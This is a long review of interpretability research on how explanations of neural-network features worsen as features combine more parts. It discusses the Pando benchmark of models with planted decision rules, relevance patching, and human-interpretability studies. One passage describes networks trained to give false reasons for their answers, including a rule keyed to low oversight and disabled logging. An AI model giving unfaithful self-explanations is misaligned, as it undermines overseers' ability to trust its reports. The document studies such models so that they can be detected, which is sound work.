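Bussmann and colleagues treat a "red triangle" latent as a distortion, because the sparsity penalty produces it even when the network handles colour and shape independently. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules and expect them to separate into atoms given enough latents and a suitable sparsity limit. Leask and colleagues are less sure that a right set of units exists and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Koromilas and colleagues argue that at least some combinations, such as "Starbucks", have a meaning that is not the sum of their parts' meanings.

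There is also good reason to think that some networks need to represent combinations. If activations were only sums of colours and shapes, a picture of a red triangle and a blue square would produce the same activation as one of a blue triangle and a red square. A network that tells these pictures apart must represent which colour goes with which shape. It could do so with a "red triangle" feature or, for example, by keeping the objects at separate positions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) lists the search for such mechanisms in real networks as an open problem and says even finding none would be an important result.

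Looking at the latent cannot settle the matter. A merged latent responds to red triangles and to neither red squares nor blue triangles, so its second difference is √2 whether or not the network represents the combination. The comparison has to use the activations themselves. With *h* for the activation vector, researchers could calculate

$$D=h(\text{red triangle})-h(\text{red square})-h(\text{blue triangle})+h(\text{blue square})$$

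If the network only adds colours and shapes, *D* is zero. Otherwise, *D* is the part of the activation that depends on the combination. Subtracting *D* from the activation for a red triangle and running the rest of the network would show whether the network uses it.

| *D* in the activations | Effect on the output | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| zero | colour and shape have additive effects | the merged latent comes from the autoencoder |
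| zero | colour and shape interact | the network combines them in a later layer |
| nonzero | removing *D* changes the output | the network represents the combination and uses it |
| nonzero | removing *D* changes nothing | the combination is present, but this output does not depend on it |

*D* will rarely be exactly zero, because networks rescale their activations and the examples differ in other ways. Researchers would need to average *D* over many examples and compare the result with the average for pairs that should not interact.

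They could also establish the right answer in advance by training two networks on the same pictures. One would have to name the colour and the shape separately, and the other would give a special answer only for red triangles. If *D* confirmed that only the second network represents the combination, they could train identical autoencoders on both. A "red triangle" latent that appeared in both dictionaries would then be an error in the first and a real feature in the second, even though its top examples and explanation score could be the same.

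## How fast explanations get worse as planted rules grow

Pando, which Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026, lets researchers measure how explanations change as a planted rule gets longer. It contains 720 models, each a copy of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned on 100,000 examples to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new inputs, so the models had learned long and short rules about equally well.

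Each input has ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as Toyota or BMW, and five are numbers, such as a year or a price. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. Each path through the tree tests every field in the rule and ends in a leaf, which holds the answer, so the tree has 2 leaves with one field and 16 with four.

The agent that tries to explain the network consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 writes the rule from the ten example decisions and the output of at most one interpretability tool, and GPT-4.1 applies it to the other 90 inputs. The table shows results for networks that were not trained to explain themselves, and each number is based on about 60 networks.

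| Score | Tool | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy (%) | none | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Held-out accuracy (%) | relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Field F1 (%) | none | 92.5 | 75.5 | 44.5 | 34.0 |
| Field F1 (%) | relevance patching | 98.6 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 56.7 |

With four fields and no tool, the agent's rule predicts the network's answers only slightly better than a coin toss. Copying the answer of the most similar example, which requires no rule, does a little better, at 59.0%.

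Relevance patching, the best of the tools, raises accuracy by 6.5 points on rules with two fields but only 3.6 points on those with four. Its advantage in field F1, however, grows from 6.1 points with one field to 22.7 with four. On four-field rules, the agent names about 1.8 of the four correct fields with the tool and 1.1 without it. With the tool, 81% of the fields the agent names are correct, so its main mistake is leaving fields out.

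Some of these omissions come from the instructions, which ask GPT-5.1 for a concise rule and tell it to use Occam's razor. Zhong and colleagues show an example from an improved version of the agent, whose instructions tell it to start with one or two fields. The planted rule used a car's drivetrain, horsepower and colour. Relevance patching gave these three fields the highest average scores (14.2, 12.4 and 7.7, compared with 6.3 for the year). GPT-5.1 still left out horsepower when it turned the scores into a rule, which reached 75% accuracy.

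### How relevance patching works

Relevance patching (RelP) is a fast approximation of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and record how the output changes. This measures the effect directly but needs a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching, an older approximation, estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference in each activation by its gradient. But a gradient only describes very small changes, so the estimate can be far off for large ones.

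RelP also works backward through the network once, but it replaces the gradient at several kinds of step:

- **Activation functions:** The function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is flat near an input of −0.75, so the gradient there is zero even though the function outputs −0.17. RelP uses the ratio of output to input instead, which is about 0.23.
- **Products:** In 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each factor a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the credits so that they add up to 6.
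- **Attention and normalisation:** RelP treats the attention weights and the scaling factors as constants, so credit flows only through the values that they multiply.

*RelP* (2025) compared both shortcuts with activation patching on 100 prompts in each of eight language models. RelP's estimates were closer to the patching results, particularly for the feed-forward layers and for the running sum that connects the layers.

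Pando uses only the backward pass and copies no activations. The calculation starts from the difference between the network's scores for "yes" and "no" and traces it back to each input token. The agent receives the size of each token's result, added up by field. For one network with the rule "yes if the car is used", the correct field, condition, ranked first by a small margin on a single input, with a score of 7.85 against 6.82 for price, 4.80 for year and 0.91 for colour.

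The lead is narrow partly because some fields score highly whatever the rule is. Across the car networks, price averages 7.3 when the rule doesn't use it, while the number of seats averages 7.7 when the rule does. A price takes up several tokens, and adding up their scores probably inflates the total. Comparing a field with its own usual score avoids this problem. When one network's rule uses a field and another's doesn't, RelP scores the field higher in the first network about 90% of the time. The agent can't make that comparison because it sees only one network at a time.

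The scores are also all positive, with one per field. They can indicate which fields are in a rule, but not its thresholds or how the fields combine.

### Why autoencoders and circuit tracing added little

Sparse autoencoders gave the agent almost no help. With the most relevant latents and their descriptions, the agent's accuracy was 94.1%, 81.3%, 65.9% and 58.0% for one to four fields, within three points of its accuracy without a tool. Circuit tracing, which graphs how sparse features influence each other between the input and the answer, did no better, with accuracies of 92.3%, 79.2%, 65.0% and 57.2%.

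Zhong and colleagues scored each field with each tool, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from which field was being scored and how much more came from whether the rule used that field. For autoencoders, a field's score was the total activation of the latents whose descriptions mention it.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
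| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Most active autoencoder latents | 10% | 2% |
| Autoencoder latents chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |

The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. Its scores depend mostly on which field is being read, regardless of the rule. Autoencoder latents have a similar limitation. For the network with the used-car rule, one set of latents included "describing condition", but also "car brands and models" and "references to the BMW brand and its products". These latents are active because the input describes a used BMW, and they would be active whichever field the network relied on.

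The result applies to ready-made dictionaries with ready-made descriptions, which is how many people use them. It doesn't show that autoencoders can't represent planted rules. The dictionaries came from the original Gemma model, and fine-tuning added the rules later, so there was no reason for a latent to match one. Zhong and colleagues left the dictionaries unchanged because of the cost and to keep the comparison fair. They also worried that training on relevant data would effectively give the tool extra examples of the network's answers. The scoring could also miss useful latents whose descriptions don't name a field.

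Conditions favoured RelP, by contrast, because each field occupies its own few tokens, which makes it easy to add up scores by field. Zhong and colleagues therefore trust their negative results more than their positive ones. They also had an AI agent, Claude Code, search for improvements for about 25 hours. It tried 78 versions, including several with autoencoder features, and raised accuracy on the car networks from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7%, but found no new source of information.

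### What ten examples can show

The agent's accuracy would fall with longer rules even if its tools were perfect, because ten examples cover a smaller part of a larger tree. If a tree has *L* equally likely leaves, the expected share of leaves that appear among ten random examples is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{10}$$

If an agent knew every field and threshold and only had to learn the answer in each leaf, it would be right on the leaves it had seen and would guess on the rest. The second and third rows of the table are calculations for this hypothetical agent, and the other accuracies are Pando's measurements.

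| | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Leaves seen in ten examples | 100% | 94% | 74% | 48% |
| Accuracy if every split is known | 100% | 97% | 87% | 74% |
| Tree search | 97.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 58.2% |
| Relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| No tool | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |

When the planted rule grows from one field to four, the agent without a tool loses 37 points. The hypothetical agent loses 26, although it never has to identify a field. Most of a 37-point drop could therefore come from having too few examples to fill in the leaves.

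Tree search, a baseline that uses neither a language model nor the network's internals, supports this reading. It generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. Although it is designed to look for the right kind of rule, its score drops 39 points because too many different trees fit the same ten examples.

For a rough count, suppose each field has one fixed threshold, so that a rule consists only of a choice of fields and an answer for each leaf. Zhong and colleagues required "yes" to make up 40% to 60% of the answers, which limits the possible combinations. The table converts the number of possible rules into bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so ten answers provide at most ten.

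| Bits needed to specify | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| which fields | 3.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| the answers in the leaves | 1.0 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 15.1 |
| the whole rule | 4.3 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 22.8 |

The count is slightly too high for the shorter rules because some are duplicates, and too low overall because real thresholds vary. Even so, ten answers are generally not enough to identify a rule with three or four fields. A language model stronger than GPT-5.1 could use the examples better, but it couldn't get more than ten bits from ten answers.

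The count also explains why RelP's large advantage in field F1 improves accuracy so little on four-field rules. Even a tool that identified every field correctly would leave about 15 bits to learn from ten answers on a four-field rule, compared with about 6 on a three-field rule.

Three-field rules are therefore the best place to look for failures of the tools themselves. With the same ten examples, knowing every split would raise accuracy from 64.5% to about 87%, a gain of 22 points. RelP gained only 6.4 of those points, and the autoencoder only 1.4.

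Guessing earns a higher field F1 on longer rules, because they leave fewer wrong fields to pick. An agent that names the right number of fields at random would score 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on rules with one to four fields. The agent without a tool scores 34.0% on four-field rules. This is below the 40% baseline, but the agent names only about two fields per rule, and two random fields would score about 27%. Because the baseline rises, the raw F1 scores understate how much worse the agent gets at identifying fields as rules grow.

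#### More information about the rule

If a lack of information causes much of the decline, tools should help most when examples are scarcest. Averaged over rules of all lengths, the agent with RelP scored about 10 points higher than the agent without a tool when given three examples, and 4.7 points higher when given ten. The gap narrowed further as Zhong and colleagues raised the number of examples to 50.

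The networks' own explanations can also provide the missing information. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the networks to state the true reason after each answer, for example that the oversight level was low and logging was off. An agent that saw the first ten tokens of these reasons averaged 81.8% accuracy over all rule lengths, compared with 73.0% without them. Another third had learned to give reasons based on fields that the rule did not use, and reading those reasons lowered the agent's accuracy slightly, from 75.0% to 73.1%. A network's explanation of itself can therefore be more useful than any of the tools, but only if it is true, and checking this is one of the reasons to use tools.

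### Rules of equal length are not equally complex

Pando's columns sort rules by the number of fields in the tree, but a tree can include a field that doesn't affect its output. If both branches of the "leather or cloth" test lead to "yes", for example, the car's interior doesn't change the answer. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reanalysed 80 of the car networks and found that this is common. They call the complexity that remains after discounting such tests the rule's effective complexity, and measure it by how well the best single-field rule reproduces the answers.

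| Fields in the tree | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Trees that one field reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 83% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 71% | 0 of 20 |

Half of the two-field trees depend on only one field. One of the three-field trees depends only on whether the car is used, and all nine methods that Wang and colleagues tried recovered it perfectly. The same methods averaged 63% on another three-field tree, which depends on brand, seats and price.

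The two-field column in Pando therefore mixes easy and hard rules. If half of these rules are as easy as one-field rules, the agent without a tool must average about 73% on the other half to reach its overall 83.9%. With RelP, it must average about 84% on that half. By this rough estimate, adding a second field that matters lowers the agent's average by about 21 points without a tool and 12 with RelP, roughly twice the drop in the original table.

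Among trees of the same nominal length, effective complexity predicts success well. The rank correlation between the accuracy of the best one-field rule and the accuracy of the explanation was 0.76 without a tool, 0.77 with autoencoders and 0.78 with circuit tracing. It was lower with RelP, at 0.59, which would be consistent with RelP helping most when one field isn't enough.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect. An XOR of two fields is much smaller than a similar odd-or-even rule on four fields, but no single field predicts either rule better than chance.

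#### Pando has almost no plain ANDs

The leaves are random, but "yes" must cover 40% to 60% of inputs, which excludes ANDs of balanced conditions. In a two-field tree with balanced splits, each leaf covers about a quarter of the inputs, so two leaves must be "yes" and two "no". Of the six ways to arrange this, four depend on only one field and two are XORs. An AND of two conditions has a single "yes" leaf, which covers about 25% of inputs, and ANDs of three or four conditions cover even less.

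Pando's figures therefore describe a decline for irregular yes-or-no tables, not for plain conjunctions such as "motif A and motif B", which could be easier or harder to explain. Conjunctions are easier to specify because an AND has one "yes" leaf however many fields it has, so an agent that knew to look for an AND would have far fewer bits to learn. But they give RelP less signal. Changing either field of an XOR always changes the answer, whereas changing the first field in an AND of two balanced conditions matters only when the second condition holds, which is half the time. With four conditions, it matters for one input in eight.

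#### Damage from planting the rule

Networks with longer rules also lose more of their general chat ability. Wang and colleagues tested Pando's networks on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, and found that those with one-field rules kept 90% of the original model's score, while those with four-field rules kept 80%. Training a network on a longer rule seems to disrupt it more, which could make it harder to interpret for reasons unrelated to the rule's logic.

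To test whether the planting method matters, Wang and colleagues planted the same 80 rules again by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new networks followed their rules just as accurately as the old ones and lost less of their general ability. The logit lens tended to improve most in the networks that recovered most of that ability. For one three-field rule, its accuracy rose from 56% to 76%. Some of a tool's apparent failure on long rules may therefore come from how researchers planted them.

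The agent's answers vary from run to run, however, so results for a single network need caution. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on one three-field rule, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. It proposed several different rules, including one based on whether an odd number of three conditions held, but never found the right one. On a one-field rule, all five runs were perfect. Longer rules therefore make explanations less repeatable as well as less accurate. To reduce this noise in their comparisons, Wang and colleagues dropped the best and worst of five runs and averaged the rest.

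### Simulations with planted motifs

*Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?*, the large 2025 simulation, is more favourable about rules planted in DNA, concluding that most networks are interpretable to some extent if researchers correctly specify how the sequences determine the outcome. A single convolutional layer was enough to discover motifs, which the paper attributes to the way such a layer shares its gradient among neighbouring letters. Networks with attention were accurate, but in some settings other designs showed a closer link between accuracy and interpretability.

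This doesn't contradict Pando, because the two studies test different things. The simulation tests whether networks capture the motifs and interactions when they learn the rules from many labelled sequences. Pando uses networks that have already learned the rules, and tests whether someone can write a rule down after seeing ten answers. Even when a network has learned a combination perfectly, ten answers can be too few for someone to describe it. The simulation's conclusion also covers which networks and conditions work, not how much recovery drops with each additional motif, so it has no equivalent of Pando's four columns.

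*Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*, an earlier simulation study, reached more guarded conclusions. It planted motifs for 26 transcription factors in three kinds of arrangement: the same motif repeated three to five times within 120 letters, four different motifs grouped in a small window, and imitations of enhanceosomes, in which several proteins bind DNA as a tightly organised group. The networks learned such combinations in some settings with carefully defined training data, but the study advises caution about reading biology into a network's features in many common situations.

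The rule is also hard to specify correctly outside a simulation, because nobody knows the complete rule behind real binding data.

### Letting the agent choose its inputs

Pando's ten examples are random, and Zhong and colleagues note that random inputs often miss the informative branches of a large tree. An agent that could choose its inputs would need fewer. It could change one field at a time to find which fields matter, then test each combination of those fields once. If four fields are known to matter, testing every combination takes 16 runs, while 16 random inputs would reach only about 10 of the 16 leaves.

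*FIND* (2023) is an earlier benchmark that allows such experiments. It provides functions with a known structure for a language model to investigate. For a function that responds to certain words, the model might try "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", look at the outputs and choose what to try next. It then returns a description, which the benchmark compares with the true one or uses to simulate the function. *FIND* concludes that methods based only on the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks robustly. Much stronger models have since appeared, so this conclusion is weak evidence about what an agent could do now.

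MAIA, from 2024, applies the same idea to images. Liu and colleagues describe it as a model that handles both images and text and uses interpretability tools to find out what a part of a vision network responds to. It does this by repeatedly creating new images and selecting examples. Its developers also tested it on synthetic neurons whose behaviour they had defined. Some respond to either of two concepts, and others respond to one concept only when another is present. The second kind is close to a conjunction, and an agent that can edit images can test it directly by removing one of the two objects. Like *FIND*, these tests vary the kind of function the agent has to describe, but neither increases the number of parts while keeping the logic the same.

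### Is there a common rate of decline?

These studies don't show a common rate of decline. Only Pando measures explanations at each of several rule lengths, and even there the decline is uneven. Without a tool, adding one field at a time lowers accuracy by 10.5, 19.4 and then 7.3 points. The last drop is small partly because accuracy is already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Subtracting that 50% leaves 44, 34, 15 and 7 points of accuracy for rules with one, two, three and four fields without a tool, and 47, 40, 21 and 11 with RelP. The remaining accuracy falls by roughly half from two fields to three and again from three to four. The drop from one field to two is proportionally smaller, and half of the two-field rules were really one-field rules, so these figures don't establish that each additional field halves the quality of an explanation.

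The number of examples matters even more. The next table shows the same calculation for the agent that knows every split, with three, ten and fifty examples.

| Number of examples | 1 field | 4 fields | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 59% | 35 points |
| 10 | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

The rules are identical in all three rows, but the fall ranges from 2 to 35 points. A real agent would do worse than this because it would also have to find the fields and thresholds. A figure such as "37 points from one field to four" applies only to ten random examples. To compare rates across studies, researchers would have to report accuracy for several numbers of examples and count only the parts that affect the answer.

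## When a complex feature is no harder to explain than a simple one

Explanations in Pando got much worse as the planted rules grew, but those rules were arbitrary tables of answers that nobody has a word for. People often do have words for features learned from real data. For example, a vision network needs a lot of computation to detect whiskers, but one word describes the result. A complex feature can be one that takes a lot of computation, one whose shortest description is long, or one that people find hard to grasp, and a feature can be complex in one of these senses and simple in the others.

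### How much computation a feature needs

Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measure computation with a quantity called V-information. The usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another, Shannon's mutual information, doesn't work here. Encrypting an image preserves all of its information but makes it nearly impossible to use. V-information counts only what a limited family of decoders, *V*, can extract:

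$$I_V(x\to z)=H_V(z)-H_V(z\mid x)$$

Here *z* is the feature's strength. The first term is the best decoder's average error (its log loss) when it has to predict *z* without seeing *x*, and the second is its error when it sees *x*. Fel and colleagues use linear decoders. For these, V-information equals the variance of *z* multiplied by *R*², the share of that variance that the decoder explains. They fit a decoder at each of *n* layers and average the results:

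$$K=1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}I_V\big(f_\ell(x)\to z\big)$$

The activations of layer ℓ are *f*_ℓ(*x*). If a feature *z* has a variance of 1, its complexity *K* is one minus the average *R*² of linear decoders that predict *z* from each layer's activations. A feature with an *R*² of 0.9 at each of four layers has a complexity of 0.1. A feature with *R*² values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 has a complexity of 0.65, because most of the network has to run before a linear decoder can read it.

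Fel and colleagues measured the complexity of 10,000 directions in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs. They grouped similar directions and compared 30 of the groups. The simplest included the colours of sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The most complex included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers. Complex features tended to appear later in training, were less stable when the image was noisy, and each had less influence on the network's decisions. The researchers didn't test whether people find these features hard to understand, but "whiskers" is as short and familiar a description as "watermark".

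The number of parts does affect this measure, but so do the rule that combines them and how often each motif occurs. Suppose a layer represents several motifs as separate directions, and each motif is present in half of the sequences, independently of the others. Before any neuron computes an AND, a linear decoder can already explain two-thirds of the variance of "A and B" but none of the variance of "A XOR B" (additivity residuals of ⅓ and 1). For an AND of four motifs, it can explain 4/15, or 27%, so the two-part XOR counts as more complex than the four-part AND. If each motif instead occurs in only 1% of sequences, the decoder explains just 2% of the variance of "A and B".

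The measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible to read linearly. If a layer instead prepares information for a later step, *K* overestimates the feature's complexity.

### How long its shortest description is

A feature that takes many steps to compute may still have a short description. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down, provided it still matches what the model does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small linear classifier that turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. Gauderis and colleagues describe the classifier as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and count 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight.

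| Version of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one block that computes everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| a shared step that feeds both the animal and the colour output | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| separate paths for animal and colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The version with separate paths has three times as many pieces as the single block, but it is simpler, with a description 17% shorter. Each path needs weights only for the inputs it uses, which saves more bits than the extra wiring adds.

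Gauderis and colleagues call their encoding naive and say the direction of the change matters more than the exact numbers, but the direction also depends on how many bits each box or wire takes. If each took 75 bits instead of 16, the single block would be slightly shorter than the version with separate paths.

The totals also cover only the structure of the model. Gauderis and colleagues add a separate term for the effort of matching each piece to a human concept, which depends on the reader, and they warn that a concise description may still be hard to interpret. They hope that compression will usually help, based on a conjecture that people can understand most of a capable model's important behaviour.

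### How hard people find a rule

Psychologists measured how difficult rules were long before anyone applied such rules to neurons. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects were all the combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. There are only six types of division, if divisions count as the same type when they differ only by swapping the roles of colour, shape and size, or by swapping the values of any of these.

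The table lists these rules with the difficulty that Shepard and colleagues found. Formula length is the number of times properties appear in the shortest formula for the rule that uses only AND, OR and NOT. The next column gives the share of variance that a linear decoder can explain if all eight objects are equally common. These two columns are calculations, not experimental results.

| Which objects belong to the group | Properties that matter | Formula length | Linear decoder | Difficulty for people |
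|---|---|---|---|---|
| black ones | 1 | 1 | 100% | easiest |
| black triangles and white squares | 2 | 4 | 0% | second easiest |
| large ones if black, small ones if triangular | 3 | 4 | 50% | middle |
| those with at least two of: black, triangular, large | 3 | 5 | 75% | middle |
| black ones, but with the large triangle swapped for its white twin | 3 | 6 | 25% | middle |
| those with an odd number of: black, triangular, large | 3 | 10 | 0% | hardest |

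People learned "black triangles and white squares", which is an XOR, more easily than "at least two of three", but the XOR would be harder for a linear decoder. The number of properties a rule depends on is also a rough guide to difficulty at best, since four of the rules depend on all three properties and one of these was clearly harder than the others.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, tested 41 kinds of rule and concluded that difficulty rises in proportion to the length of the shortest formula. By this measure, an AND of three properties, with a length of 3, should be easier than an XOR of two, with a length of 4. The fit is weaker than it first appeared, because Feldman counted a length of 6 for all three rules of middle difficulty, but two of them have shorter formulas, shown in the table. One of these is as short as the XOR's, yet people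 found the XOR easier.

Participants in these experiments learned a rule from feedback, and they could see that colour, shape and size were what varied. But someone explaining a neuron first has to work out which of thousands of properties matter.

Shortening an explanation doesn't always help its readers. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had people apply sets of written rules. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated mentions of the same variable. Inventing a term for "A and B within ten letters" would shorten later sentences that use it, but readers would have to learn the term first. Readers also sometimes did better with a longer English description than with a semantic regex.

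### Combinations that already have a name

A car detector may well require several parts in a particular arrangement, such as wheels below a body and windows above. Describing that arrangement would take a long sentence, but the word "car" is enough because readers already know how the parts fit together. The explanation can therefore be short even though the feature is just as complex to compute.

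The benefit of naming a pair of motifs can be measured in bits. Picking one of JASPAR's 1,019 vertebrate motifs takes about 10 bits, so specifying an unnamed pair takes about 20 each time, ignoring its spacing. Defining a name for the pair takes about 20 bits once, and each mention then takes about 10, so the name saves bits from the third mention on. This makes naming worthwhile for a pair that appears throughout the genome, but not for one that matters for just one neuron.

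A combination of motifs can be as easy to explain as a single motif when biologists already have one name for it. AP-1, the activator whose site SEAM found in fruit fly DNA, is a pair of proteins. Its usual site, TGACTCA, contains two half-sites, TGA and TCA, which are the same sequence read from opposite strands. JASPAR has a single entry for the pair DDIT3::CEBPA, so NeuronMotif could match a pattern for two proteins to one name. Biologists also treat the two halves of the REST site as one motif.

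Such names work best when the spacing is fixed, because a position weight matrix has a fixed width. A matrix for the compact form of the REST site doesn't cover its more widely spaced forms. Soft syntax, which allows a range of distances, is even less likely to have a catalogue entry. AP-1 and "A and B within ten letters" both have two parts, but the second is therefore harder to describe, mainly because it has no standard name.

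A familiar name can also hide mistakes. "Car" implies wheels, windows, a body and other parts, but the network may respond to only two of these. Researchers therefore still need to test a named combination with contrast cases, such as pictures of a car without wheels or of wheels on a cart.

### Directions that are clearer than single neurons

Combining neurons can make a feature easier to recognise. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, measure how clear a direction is by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. They call this the interpretability index, *II*. For two neurons *a* and *b*, they define feature synergy as

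$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a,b)=II(a+b)-\max\big[II(a),II(b)\big]$$

A positive synergy means that the sum of the two neurons is clearer than either neuron alone. Suppose one neuron responds equally to cats and cars, and another to cats and horses. Their sum is twice as strong for cats as for cars or horses, so its top images all show cats. Suppose also that two images have a similarity of 1 if they show the same kind of thing and 0 otherwise. A neuron whose top five images show three cats and two cars then has an index of 0.4. If the other neuron also scores 0.4, the synergy is 0.6, because the sum has an index of 1. The cat feature is therefore a combination of two neurons but a single direction.

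Such pairs exist in real networks, but they aren't typical. Klindt and colleagues tested every pair of neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small photographs. Most pairs had negative synergy, and pairing helped least when a neuron was already clear. On the whole, directions that pointed towards clusters of similar activations were clearer than single neurons. The same was true of recordings from the visual cortex of macaques.

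This is fairly weak evidence about what networks learn. The gap between neurons and cluster directions also appeared in untrained networks, so it may come partly from the images and the clustering. The automatic similarity measure agreed reasonably well with human judgments only for early layers. The pairs were also sums, not ANDs, and top images are often not enough to distinguish the two.

#### Testing people instead of a similarity measure

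In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with learned directions by testing people. They recruited 481 participants and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed attention and practice checks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating set. Guessing would be right half the time.

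For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They tested the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrast images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
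| VGG16, with contrast images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment was meant to keep participants from relying on image category alone. If the strong images all show fish and the weak ones all show dogs, a participant can pick the new fish without noticing that the neuron responds to scales. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weak images from the same categories as the strong ones or from related categories. The advantage of learned directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, although the researchers suspect that the control only partly worked.

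Learned directions were also clearer in deeper layers, with correlations between depth and clarity of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For single neurons, the correlations were weaker and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If deeper features generally combine more parts, the extra parts did not confuse people. However, depth accounted for only 12% to 14% of the variation in clarity between directions, so many directions did not follow this trend.

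Participants can answer correctly without identifying the complete rule. If a direction responds only when wheels and windows appear together, a participant who notices just the wheels will still answer correctly unless the other image shows wheels without windows. The results are good evidence that the learned directions look more coherent than neurons, but weaker evidence that people could describe them correctly.

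### Precise descriptions and larger dictionaries

Describing a feature is harder than recognising it. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) score written descriptions in a way that separates the two. To score clarity, a language model writes new texts from the description, and the score measures how well the feature's activation distinguishes these from random texts. To score responsiveness and purity, a language model judges whether natural texts contain the described concept. Responsiveness measures whether texts with the concept activate the feature more than others do, and purity measures whether other texts also activate it strongly. A fourth score, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature makes the model it belongs to write about the concept.

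In one of their examples, a description leaves out part of a combination. The latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but it is described only as responding to "belt". The description scores well on natural texts because those that activate the latent contain the word. It scores badly on clarity because a language model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing, which don't activate the latent.

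Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons and 1,000 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and latents from a larger dictionary.

| Features described | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| latents from a dictionary of about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| latents from a dictionary of about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Latents were purer than neurons, but it was harder to describe them precisely enough to activate them. This seems to conflict with the experiments on people, in which learned directions did better than neurons. But those participants only had to recognise more examples of the same kind, not write a description that someone else could use. Recognition is closer to what responsiveness and purity measure, and latents from the smaller dictionary beat neurons on both. The experiments on people also used images and much smaller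 dictionaries, so the difference in task may not be the whole explanation.

The larger dictionary scored worse on all three measures. Puri and colleagues suggest that it divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words. Its latents may well be combinations, such as a word together with a particular context, but the scores don't establish this because nobody counted how many parts each latent has.

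How the descriptions were written mattered about as much. For latents from the smaller dictionary, clarity ranged from 0.39 when a very small language model wrote the descriptions to 0.61 when GPT-4o did. A low score can therefore result from a weak explainer as well as from a difficult feature.

### Why layer depth is a poor stand-in for the number of parts

Explanation scores do not fall steadily with layer depth, as they should if later features combine more parts and combinations are harder to explain. Depth is only a substitute here for the number of parts in a natural feature, which researchers rarely know.

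In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues released DAFI (*From Input to Output*), an agent that drafts a description of a latent, tests it and revises it for up to ten rounds. To test a description, a language model writes texts that should activate the latent and near misses that should not. Activation coverage is the share of texts meant to activate the latent that do, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that do not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are.

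The table lists these scores alongside the clarity scores that Puri and colleagues found for neurons. Each measure can be compared across layers, but not with the other measure.

| Features described | Measure | Layers | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B neurons | clarity | 3, 12, 20, 25 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.67, 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B latents, first draft | input score | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 0.93, 0.82, 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 |
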